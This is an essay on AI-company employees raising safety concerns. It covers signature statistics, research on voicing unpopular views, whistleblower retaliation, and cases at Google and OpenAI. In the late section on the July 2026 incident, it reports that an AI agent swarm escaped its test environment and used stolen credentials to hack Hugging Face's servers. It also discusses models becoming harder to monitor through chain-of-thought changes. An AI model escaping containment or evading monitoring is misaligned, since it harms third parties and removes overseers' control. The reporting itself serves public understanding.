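Employees at companies that did not endorse the statement provide a better test. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduced, compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff | Company's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Endorsed the statement |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Endorsed the statement |
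| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | No immediate reply to CNN |

The company that had not endorsed the statement had the lowest share of signatories. Google's true share is even lower, because people from across Google signed, while Trask's staff total of 10,219 covers only a fraction of its workforce. Fear could explain the gap, but so could the many Google employees who don't work on AI, or Anthropic's habit of hiring people who worry about it. Meta declined to comment, CNN reported in ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), but 62 of its staff had signed by the first evening.

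Amazon's staff have protested with less support from above. In January 2020, 357 employees contributed to a public post criticising the company's record on climate change, defying a rule that they ask permission before speaking publicly on the subject (Newcomb, 2020, *More than 350 Amazon employees risk their jobs*). In late 2025, more than 1,000 anonymously signed a letter warning that the company's approach to AI would damage democracy, jobs and the environment (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). A group about as large as the one behind *Pacing the Frontier* was therefore not enough to make people feel safe criticising their own employer.

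Some people stayed anonymous even at companies that endorsed the statement, perhaps because they feared trouble from people other than their employer. One OpenAI signatory expected his decision to upset his online followers who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Others may have worried about a future employer or harassment by strangers.

Mild wording made signing easier. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they did not want a pause. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. The total counts their signatures equally, so it measures support for preparing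 to slow down but gives little idea of how many signatories wanted to slow down.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In game theory, something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Employees could have a thousand private conversations and still be unsure what people at rival companies thought, but they all learned it at once from the public list. The statement also surprised close observers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI two years earlier, became more optimistic about how companies and governments would handle advanced AI, largely because of the statement. Thezvi concluded from the number of signatures that support was stronger than he had thought.

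## Whether to ration unpopular views or state them plainly

Someone who knows that many colleagues share her doubts still has to decide how much to tell an official, funder or manager who may not share them. Some people advise saving unpopular opinions for when they matter most, because each one makes listeners take her less seriously. Others advise saying plainly what she thinks the main problem is, because a softened version misleads people.

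### Credit for conforming

The psychologist Edwin Hollander proposed in 1958 that members of a group build up "idiosyncrasy credits", the goodwill that lets someone depart from the group's norms without losing standing. Members earn credits by being useful and following the norms, spend them when they deviate, and lose influence if they run out.

Hollander tested part of this in an experiment published in 1960. Small groups of engineering students worked on a problem over 15 rounds. One member of each group secretly worked for Hollander and was nearly always right. In some groups this member broke the agreed procedures from the start, for example by speaking out of turn, and in others he followed them for the first five or ten rounds. The students took his advice more often if he had conformed first.

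This supports waiting before breaking the rules, but it is weaker evidence for waiting before voicing unpopular opinions. The students could see after every round that the man was right, so he earned credit quickly, which someone who warns of a danger years away can't do.

Peter Wildeford, now at the AI Policy Network, popularised a similar idea in 2014 as "weirdness points", arguing that people have a limited number to spend. Someone who urges her friends to give away half their income, become vegan, pay to have their bodies frozen after death and support open borders will probably persuade them of nothing, but might succeed if she argued for only one of these. Wildeford also recommended dressing conventionally and promoting more "normal" policies that are almost as good, such as a better tax credit for low-paid workers instead of a universal basic income. He warned that his evidence was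 not very strong, and called for market research on how odd people find each belief.

The case for rationing unpopular views depends on how quickly credibility falls with each extra view, which neither Hollander nor Wildeford measured. Suppose an analyst has two unusual proposals of equal value. If she raises one, an official has a 30% chance of adopting it. If she raises both, he takes her less seriously and has a 12% chance of adopting each. She should raise only one, because she can then expect 0.30 adoptions instead of 0.24. But if raising both lowered each chance only to 20%, she could expect 0.40 adoptions and should raise both.

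The adviser in Morris's model who hid her opinion of Cuba was rationing too, and the official was worse informed as a result.

### Objections to a fixed budget

Hollander's credits can grow, whereas Wildeford wrote of a fixed amount. Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argued in "The economy of weirdness" that how much an unusual view harms the speaker also depends on what the speaker needs from the audience. Many unusual views put off most people and strongly attract a few. Suppose a view repels 90% of people and delights the other 10%. An employee with one supervisor has a 10% chance of pleasing him. The founder of a research group who needs money from only one of 20 funders has an 88% chance of delighting at least one, if their tastes are independent.

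Grace also pointed out that hiding views has drawbacks. A person who conceals her main concern gets advice about something she cares less about, and may look unreliable when she changes causes without explaining why. Some unusual views also make more sense together. Freezing bodies sounds less strange to someone who has heard the argument that computers may one day run copies of human minds. And an odd habit may put people off only for a while, if those who dislike it drift away and the rest get used to it. Grace remained unsure how unusual it is best to be.

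Later writers added that a strange idea that works earns back more credit than it used up. One gave the example of Elon Musk, whose reusable rockets made people more willing to believe in his next project. But Musk is famous because his ideas worked, and people whose strange ideas failed presumably lost credit. Another objection is that rationing is unfair to people who already seem odd because of their appearance or a condition such as autism. If everyone starts with the same number of points, these people have used up many of theirs before they say anything. One reader wrote that the idea of limited points had mostly made her more anxious, and probably less likeable.

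### Soares's case for plain speech

Nate Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He believes that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that many people who share his fears, especially in policy work, instead raise milder concerns, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, because they expect these to be better received.

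Soares thinks this wastes the meeting and makes listeners suspicious, because they wonder why people who really expected everyone to die would propose a law about annual reports. He also thinks listeners notice embarrassment and are more likely to treat a fear as shameful if the speaker does. A speaker can still be polite, for example by telling a senator that agreement isn't required and offering to work together on other things in the meantime.

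His evidence is mostly anecdotal. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that AI might help Iran develop nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry and could start in as little as three years.

Soares also describes the reaction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately but would not do so in public, which looks like the gap between private and public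 opinion that Kuran described.

Seven people is a small sample, and endorsing a book is easier than voting for a law. One reader who replied to *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* found it hard to learn from the endorsements without knowing more about how they were collected, since the book's authors had probably worked hard to get striking quotations. But a friend of Soares who had disagreed with him about tactics was impressed, and said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" the friend's model of what people in Washington would accept.

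### The dispute over SB 1047

That friend had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. The legislature passed it in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares understates the bill when he says it more or less required companies to file annual safety reports. It would also have required developers to have a way to shut their models down and allowed the state's attorney general to sue them.

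Soares had advised the drafters to say much more explicitly that AI could cause human extinction. After the veto, his friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law. Soares concluded the opposite, based on statements by politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance that regulation would help China or protect established companies from competition. He thought these politicians were treating AI as an ordinary industry because nobody had clearly told them otherwise. MIRI concedes in its essay that both Soares and his friend could fit the evidence to what they already believed.

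A researcher who knew some of the people behind the bill rejected the suggestion that they lacked courage, saying they were quite willing to call it "ridiculous" that AI companies faced no constraints against extreme risks. The researcher also thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and asked who would have switched to supporting it. AI companies and investors had lobbied against even the existing version. If the researcher is right, the drafters chose mild wording to win votes.

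Soares answered that the word "risks" is timid, because people use it for unlikely events, and that saying something in private is different from writing it into a bill. He also recalled telling the drafters that his approach would make the bill less likely to pass but do more good for the public debate, though he admitted this memory might be hindsight. He and the researcher may therefore have agreed that his approach would hurt the bill's chances, but disagreed about whether passing it mattered most.

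In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. This supports the friend's view that a weaker bill could become law. We can't tell from this whether a blunter campaign would have led to a stronger law a few years later.

### Confidence, doubt and timing

The same researcher objected to Soares's advice to share concerns as if they were obvious. Listeners who don't find a claim obvious may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid, and may feel awkward asking for reasons. The researcher recommended stating concerns plainly and saying which ones a listener might reasonably doubt. Most people find it easier to accept that AI will matter enormously than that it might try to seize control. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He mainly wanted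 people who were unsure whether the chance of disaster was 25% or 90% to stop letting that doubt make them sound unsure of their whole case.

Some hedging is sincere. Another participant, at the 25% end of that range, would not simply say that AI development should stop, because a movement to stop it could make many outcomes worse. He compared such a movement to the Iranian leftists who said confidently that the Shah's regime must end, without knowing what would replace it. An outsider can't easily tell this kind of caution from fear.

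The right choice may also have changed over time. A co-author of a report on AI, written mostly in 2023, remembered strong resistance behind the scenes to words such as "extinction" and even "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), but thought that by 2025 the resistance had gone and speaking honestly no longer reduced one's influence. Soares dates the change earlier, because congressional staff received him well in the summer of 2023.

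Stating a danger plainly is different from condemning the people who work on it. In the same discussion, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that advocates should call the people building advanced AI evil. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied that such language, especially a comparison with Nazis, made him less willing to talk to those who used it. Soares treated the question of whether AI company staff are evil as a distraction from his argument.

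### Messages tested on the public

Advocates have also tried different messages on the public. An organiser at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, once believed that people who joined over any complaint would later worry about extinction, much as people who turn vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The organiser persuaded a Facebook group of 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art to share PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. After about a year, the organiser decided to put extinction at the centre of every campaign. But the group might have ignored a warning about extinction too, so its lack of interest shows only that the indirect approach failed with its members.

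*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial that points the other way. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Human extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100.

Advocates might get round this by mentioning extinction later. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages as they heard them. The most persuasive account began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are small and can't show how people will vote, but this result suggests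 that a speaker can start with familiar harms and still include the worst one.

People who choose to hear the full argument may respond well to it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey that 89 people took before and after a talk and two-sided discussion of Soares's book at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something nearly as bad rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

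These people were already worried when they arrived, and there was no comparison group. The British trial measured willingness to act, while the Harvard survey measured belief, so both results could be right. Neither involved officials deciding whether to trust an adviser.

### Whether extreme groups help moderate ones

Speaking plainly might make the speaker less credible but still help her cause. A politician who has just met someone demanding a halt to AI development may find a request for safety audits reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank could also harm moderates, if the public judges the whole movement by its most extreme members.

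Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement, which was animal rights in the first experiment and climate change in the second. The researchers randomly varied the first group's aims and tactics, and always used the same moderate group as the second. In the animal rights experiment, for example, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food, and either marched peacefully or blocked traffic and threw blood and entrails on meat trucks.

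| Change in support | When the first group used radical tactics | When the first group had radical aims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For the moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | +0.24 | No reliable change |
| For the moderate climate group (100-point scale) | +3.8 | No reliable change |
| For the first animal rights group itself (7-point scale) | −0.95 | −1.93 |

The moderates' two gains were each about 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 56th percentile of support. The radical group lost much more than the moderates gained. Like the engineer with the unusual idea, it was harmed by doing something that helped others.

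Someone who warns of extinction without breaking any rules has a radical message but ordinary tactics. In these experiments, radical aims had no reliable effect on support for the moderates, and they reduced support for the radical group itself by twice as much as radical tactics did. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that speaking bluntly will make their colleagues look moderate. But the comparison is imperfect, because the radical groups demanded that people give up meat or, within a year, fossil fuels, and a warning about AI requires less of the listener. Simpson and colleagues also note that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably made the contrast stronger than it would be in ordinary life.

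Later studies disagree about whether even radical tactics help. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) studied a real campaign by Just Stop Oil on the M25, the motorway around London. According to an earlier report on the survey, the researchers questioned the same 1,415 people before and after the campaign. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The researchers did not randomly assign people to hear about the protests, so something else may have caused both changes.

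*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a much larger experiment with 8,001 French citizens, found that extreme protests did not benefit a moderate group. The protests lowered support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, with 689 people in Australia and Britain, in which disruptive protest hurt the activists' image but not support for climate action. A small loss of support would be easier to miss in samples of that size.

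An Austrian experiment with 1,407 adults may explain some of the disagreement. In *They're going too far*, a radical group increased support for a moderate one only when the moderates publicly distanced themselves from it. AI campaigners have already had reason to do this. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat allegedly made by a Stop AI activist, and that both Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. The Austrian result suggests that such statements may protect moderates. It also means that a blunt speaker may help her more cautious colleagues only if they criticise her in public.

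### A test with legislators

Rationing and plain speech are partly compatible. Someone can follow Wildeford by keeping quiet about open borders and follow Soares by telling a senator that AI may kill everyone. The two approaches conflict over whether to replace one's main concern with a milder one. Wildeford recommended starting with a small request and building up to a larger one. Soares expects officials who hear only about bioweapons this year to be exasperated when the same person warns them about extinction next year.

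An advocacy group that sincerely worries about both dangers could test who is right. It could randomly choose some US state legislators to hear about extinction at a first meeting and others to hear only about bioweapons. A year later, the same advocates would return to all of them, explain the danger of extinction and ask them to sponsor the same bill. If about 20% of one set agreed and 30% of the other, the group would need about 290 legislators in each set, out of more than 7,000 nationwide, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

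The advocates should vary their manner separately from their message, with half of the speakers in each group presenting their claims as settled and half acknowledging that experts disagree. Otherwise a blunt message might fail because the speaker sounded arrogant, and the advocates would wrongly blame the message. They should also count legislators who refuse a second meeting as refusing to sponsor the bill, since rationing is meant partly to preserve access. If more of the legislators who first heard about bioweapons sponsored the bill, that would support building up gradually. If fewer did, the advocates would have lost influence by using the milder message to protect it.

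## What dissenters lose

Wildeford and Soares disagreed about how much credibility an unpopular opinion costs. An employee also risks her pay, her chances of promotion and her job. Researchers have measured those losses mainly in ordinary workplaces and among people who exposed corporate fraud. Only a few cases at AI companies are well documented, and in most of them the employer and the employee disagree about what happened.

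### Employees who exposed fraud

The best-known figure is that 82% of employees publicly identified as having exposed alleged fraud at large US companies said that their company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties as a result. It comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at such companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, a larger share than auditors or the US financial regulator did.

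That percentage is based on three dozen people at most, and on their own accounts of why they suffered. It also covers only frauds serious enough to become public. If an accountant spots a false invoice and her manager thanks her and corrects the books, her case isn't in the data.

Surveys that include less dramatic reports find less retaliation:

| People who reported wrongdoing | Share who said they suffered retaliation |
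| --- | --- |
| Named employees who exposed large corporate frauds, 1996–2004 | 82% |
| US federal employees who believed others knew they had made a report, 2010 | About a third, including threats |
| US private-sector employees who had reported misconduct, 2013 | 21% |

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, collected the government figure, and the Ethics Resource Center, a non-profit, collected the private-sector one.

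All three figures could be accurate. Suppose 1,000 employees report fraud to their managers. In 900 cases the managers deal with it quietly, and 5% of those employees suffer for reporting it. The other 100 cases turn into scandals, and 82% of those employees suffer. Overall, 127 of the 1,000 suffer, or about 13%, but anyone who learns about whistleblowing from scandals will think the risk is 82%.

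The figures could also be too low, because they leave out people who kept quiet for fear of the harshest treatment. Rewards also affect who comes forward. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in 2021 that stronger financial incentives led people to file more lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which pays whistleblowers who expose fraud against the US government. A sample of those whistleblowers will include many who thought a payment might make up for a lost career, so their experience is a poor guide for an AI researcher with no prospect of a payment.

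### Criticism inside the firm

Most dissenters tell a manager that a plan is wrong and never contact a regulator, and the likely penalty is a worse appraisal. In *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (2012), Ethan Burris used one field study and two experiments to compare employees who challenged the way things were done with employees who spoke up in support of it. Managers saw the challengers as more threatening and less loyal, rated them as worse performers, and were less willing to back their ideas.

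The experiments matter because a field study can't rule out that poor performers complain more. An earlier study of 180 employees, published by Scott Seibert, Maria Kraimer and Michael Crant in 2001, has this weakness. Employees who spoke up more had received smaller pay rises and fewer promotions over the previous two years. Speaking up may have held them back, but people who had been passed over also had more to complain about.

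Other studies found that speaking up raised a person's standing. Mona Weiss and Elizabeth Morrison reported in 2019 that people gave higher status to colleagues who spoke up and saw them as more confident and more concerned for the group. In 2018 Elizabeth McClean and colleagues studied teams of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and then ran an experiment with working adults. Men who suggested improvements gained status and became more likely to emerge as leaders, but women who did the same gained little. Pointing out problems did not bring the same benefit as suggesting improvements.

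These results are compatible because they concern different audiences and different kinds of speech. A teammate loses nothing when a colleague has a good idea, but a manager may have designed the procedure that the colleague wants to replace. An engineer with an unusual idea may therefore gain her teammates' respect but lose the respect of the manager who decides on her promotion.

None of these studies covers someone who tells an AI company that its main product could be dangerous. Such a warning is the kind of criticism Burris studied, but it concerns the whole company instead of one procedure.

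### Timnit Gebru and Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the prejudices they pick up from internet text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had objected to, and said she would agree on a date to leave if the company did not meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group of women and their allies, criticising Google's record on diversity and advising them to stop putting effort into its programmes.

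On 2 December Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, because parts of that email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. She said publicly that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias.

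Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Google in Montreal, answered that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. His experience is a useful comparison because he worked under the same rules as Gebru. A late submission and a few missing references don't explain why Google stopped her paper if it normally approved papers with such problems. They could still be real faults, and the conditions she set allowed the company to say that she had chosen to leave.

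More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest. Two months later Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru. Mitchell had been searching her own work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said that Mitchell had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. In several later cases, OpenAI also accused employees of mishandling information.

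### Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn"

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which put at risk equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. In May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign the agreement, and that those who signed could not reveal that it existed.

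Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and bore his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the agreements.

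Both accounts may be literally true, since a company can silence people with a threat it never carries out. Kokotajlo ended up losing only his job, which he had chosen to leave. Anyone who estimated the penalty for dissent from what dissenters actually forfeited would have left this clause out, even though it may have kept many people quiet for years.

The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June. Its 13 signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing such agreements, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial and already had an anonymous hotline. It did not accept the most contentious request, that staff be allowed to publish confidential information if the hotline failed.

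Of the seven named signatories, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at either company. He said specific concerns about his employers were not his reason for signing, and he kept his job. That is mild evidence that an employee could safely sign by name, at least at a company that the letter did not mainly criticise. The signatories still at OpenAI were all anonymous, so the letter is not evidence of what would have happened to them if they had given their names.

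Two months before the letter, OpenAI had dismissed the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. The Information first reported this in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said that he had sent directors a memo criticising OpenAI's security, and that human resources had given him a formal warning for it. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had checked for sensitive details before sending it to three outside researchers for comments. OpenAI replied that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI #8* that the details of the firing came only from Aschenbrenner.

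### The safety executive dismissed in January 2026

In early 2026, the OpenAI executive opposed a version of ChatGPT that would produce erotica, according to the radio station KFGO's summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. Sayidali and colleagues add that she had raised concerns about child safety. She called the accusation that she had discriminated against a colleague "absolutely false".

Outsiders can't settle this. The company would need to show what she did to her colleague, which would expose him too if published. She would need to show that OpenAI would have handled the complaint differently if she had supported the launch. The complaint may also have been sincere and her opposition may still have tipped the decision, because managers may be less forgiving towards someone they find troublesome.

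A dismissed researcher can also lose reputation, depending on the accusation. Some employers will think better of a researcher dismissed for sharing too much with safety groups, but none will think better of one accused of discrimination. A researcher who knows that dismissal may come with a damaging allegation has more to fear than losing a salary.

### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Mikita Balesni also worked on it. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

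OpenAI dismissed all three around 1 October. In a statement that day, it accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him at a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

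On 8 October the three published a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. The company answered the next day. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) quotes its charge of a "significant breach of trust". The company also insisted, as Chan reported, that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The accounts differ on almost every point:

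| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The three researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rules | They broke clear policies, more than once | They followed the norms of the time, and the company was still writing its policies for the investigation |
| Contact with METR | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Managers gave Korbak no other reason |
| Talks with other companies | No specific allegation | Balesni had senior support, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
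| An executive's email | No specific allegation | Wang had authorised access that IT failed to remove, and opened one sensitive message by accident |
| A leak to the press | No specific allegation | They were not the source and do not know who was |
| The process | A thorough investigation | Nobody gave Korbak anything in writing, and nobody asked them about a rumoured board memo |

OpenAI's charge depends heavily on the word "clear". Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that conduct the company considered normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next. They asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety groups, which fits their claim that the rules were vague. But people who had broken a clear rule would also have reason to call it vague. A dated copy of the policy would largely settle the matter.

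In the dispute over METR, Korbak and OpenAI give different accounts of why he was dismissed. Korbak said his managers told him, without giving details, that it was for how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said only that the problem went further than work with an outside evaluator. Either Korbak's account of the meeting is wrong or incomplete, or his managers gave him a reason that the company later played down. Outsiders have no written record that would show which is true.

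Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that people can't monitor. Today staff can often catch a model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but some new designs might do more of that reasoning where staff can't read it. He said he discussed the work with directors and top executives, who could confirm or deny this. But an executive can support an agreement between companies without approving every document a negotiator sends. Balesni's defence is that he removed sensitive details, but that doesn't settle who was entitled to decide what was sensitive. Aschenbrenner's case two years earlier depended on the same question.

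Wang's account is the easiest to check. She said that an executive had given her access to their inbox for recruiting, and that she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it. Messages for both of them arrived in one combined inbox, and when she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she said, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again. OpenAI's records should show both requests and when she made them. If they match her account, the email alone would be a weak reason to dismiss her.

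The leak concerned a 1 September article in The Information about a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's newest family of models, that reportedly made the models harder to monitor. The researchers denied being the source and pointed out that the article had damaged their efforts to reach an agreement between companies. That is a reasonable argument that they had no motive to leak, though people sometimes leak things that turn out to hurt their cause. They also said they had not told the press about their dismissals.

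OpenAI's public explanation is therefore much less specific than the researchers' account, but that doesn't make it false. Employers often avoid publishing the details of a dismissal because doing so could invite a lawsuit, expose other staff or reveal the information they want to protect. The researchers had good reason to describe their conduct favourably, and readers of their letter can't know what they left out.

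The two sides claimed to agree on the policy questions. The researchers recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and protect open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. But a company can agree with a recommendation and still object to employees who pursue it too independently, so the memo is weak evidence about why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

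### What happened to the outside evaluators

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much narrower access. On 12 September, before the dismissals, Altman had promised independent evaluators access like that of employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November.

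OpenAI kept working with METR, which is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI is also working with Apollo Research, although Balesni, whom it had dismissed, was a founding member. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, checking whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them.

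But in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme falls far short of the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable. He was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, and hoped the programme would lead to the fuller access Altman had described.

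Under one of Apollo's conditions, it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. An engineer who tells Apollo about a problem therefore can't count on the public learning what it was. She may also worry that the request for confirmation will identify her.

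The researchers' prediction was partly right. OpenAI kept the partnerships but gave evaluators less access than its chief executive had offered. This does not show why it dismissed the three. After a serious incident, a company could restrict access and dismiss staff for breaking information rules, both for security reasons. It could also do both because it found outside scrutiny inconvenient.

The researchers also wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be fired without explanation for raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. If staff believe that contact with METR ended Korbak's career at OpenAI, they will be more careful with METR even if the company had an unrelated and sound reason for dismissing him. Because OpenAI kept its reasons vague, employees could not tell which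 behaviour to avoid, and a cautious person would avoid anything that might have been the reason.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

A company rarely needs to invent a reason for dismissing someone. Rules about confidential information are broad, and people who work with outsiders may break them often without anyone minding. Suppose a company has 1,050 researchers, 50 of whom have openly criticised it. A fifth of each group breaks an information rule in a given year. The company dismisses half of the critics who do so, but only 5% of the others:

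| | Critics | Other researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 50 | 1,000 |
| Broke the rule | 10 | 200 |
| Dismissed | 5 | 10 |
| Risk of dismissal | 10% | 1% |

Critics are ten times as likely as their colleagues to lose their jobs. But all five dismissed critics did break the rule, so anyone who examines their files one by one will find a valid reason for each dismissal. The company can also point out that most of the people it dismissed under the rule were not critics.

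The evidence of retaliation comes from comparing a dismissed critic's case with those of the 195 people who broke the rule and kept their jobs. The critic would need to find out who those people were and what they had shared, but the company holds those records. Le Roux's remark about Google's paper reviews was valuable because colleagues seldom make such comparisons in public, and doing so exposes them to the same risk.

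Even a full comparison might mislead. Safety researchers who criticise the company may have jobs that require them to talk to outsiders, which gives them many more chances to send the wrong document. They would then lose their jobs more often even if the policy treated everyone equally. To rule this out, an investigator would have to compare critics with people in similar jobs who had shared similar material, and a company may have only three or four such people.

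When someone objects often, being dismissed soon after an objection is only weak evidence that the objection was the cause. The safety executive lost her job within weeks of objecting to a launch, but a good safety officer might raise an objection every month, in which case any dismissal would come within a month of one. The timing is stronger evidence when someone loses her job soon after dissenting for the first time.

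Motives can also be mixed. Suppose an outspoken employee makes a mistake, and managers dismiss her because they no longer trust her, when they would have given a silent employee a warning. They could sincerely deny punishing her for her opinions, because they believe the reason was trust. OpenAI said in October that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". Trust can mean confidence that someone will protect secrets or that she will not embarrass the company. The managers Burris studied judged challengers less loyal, though the challengers had broken no rules.

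Much of the evidence never becomes public because many disputes end in settlements that require both sides to stay silent. The law can shift some of the burden of proof to the employer, but it cannot supply a record of conversations that nobody wrote down.

### Who can afford to dissent

Several of the best-known dissenters found good positions soon after leaving. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute a year after leaving Google, with $3.7 million from foundations, and Mitchell joined Hugging Face. Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Its scenario *AI 2027* reached far more readers than anything he had written at OpenAI. Izmailov became a professor at New York University. After his dismissal, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that was managing more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety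 had taken second place to products, joined Anthropic within two weeks.

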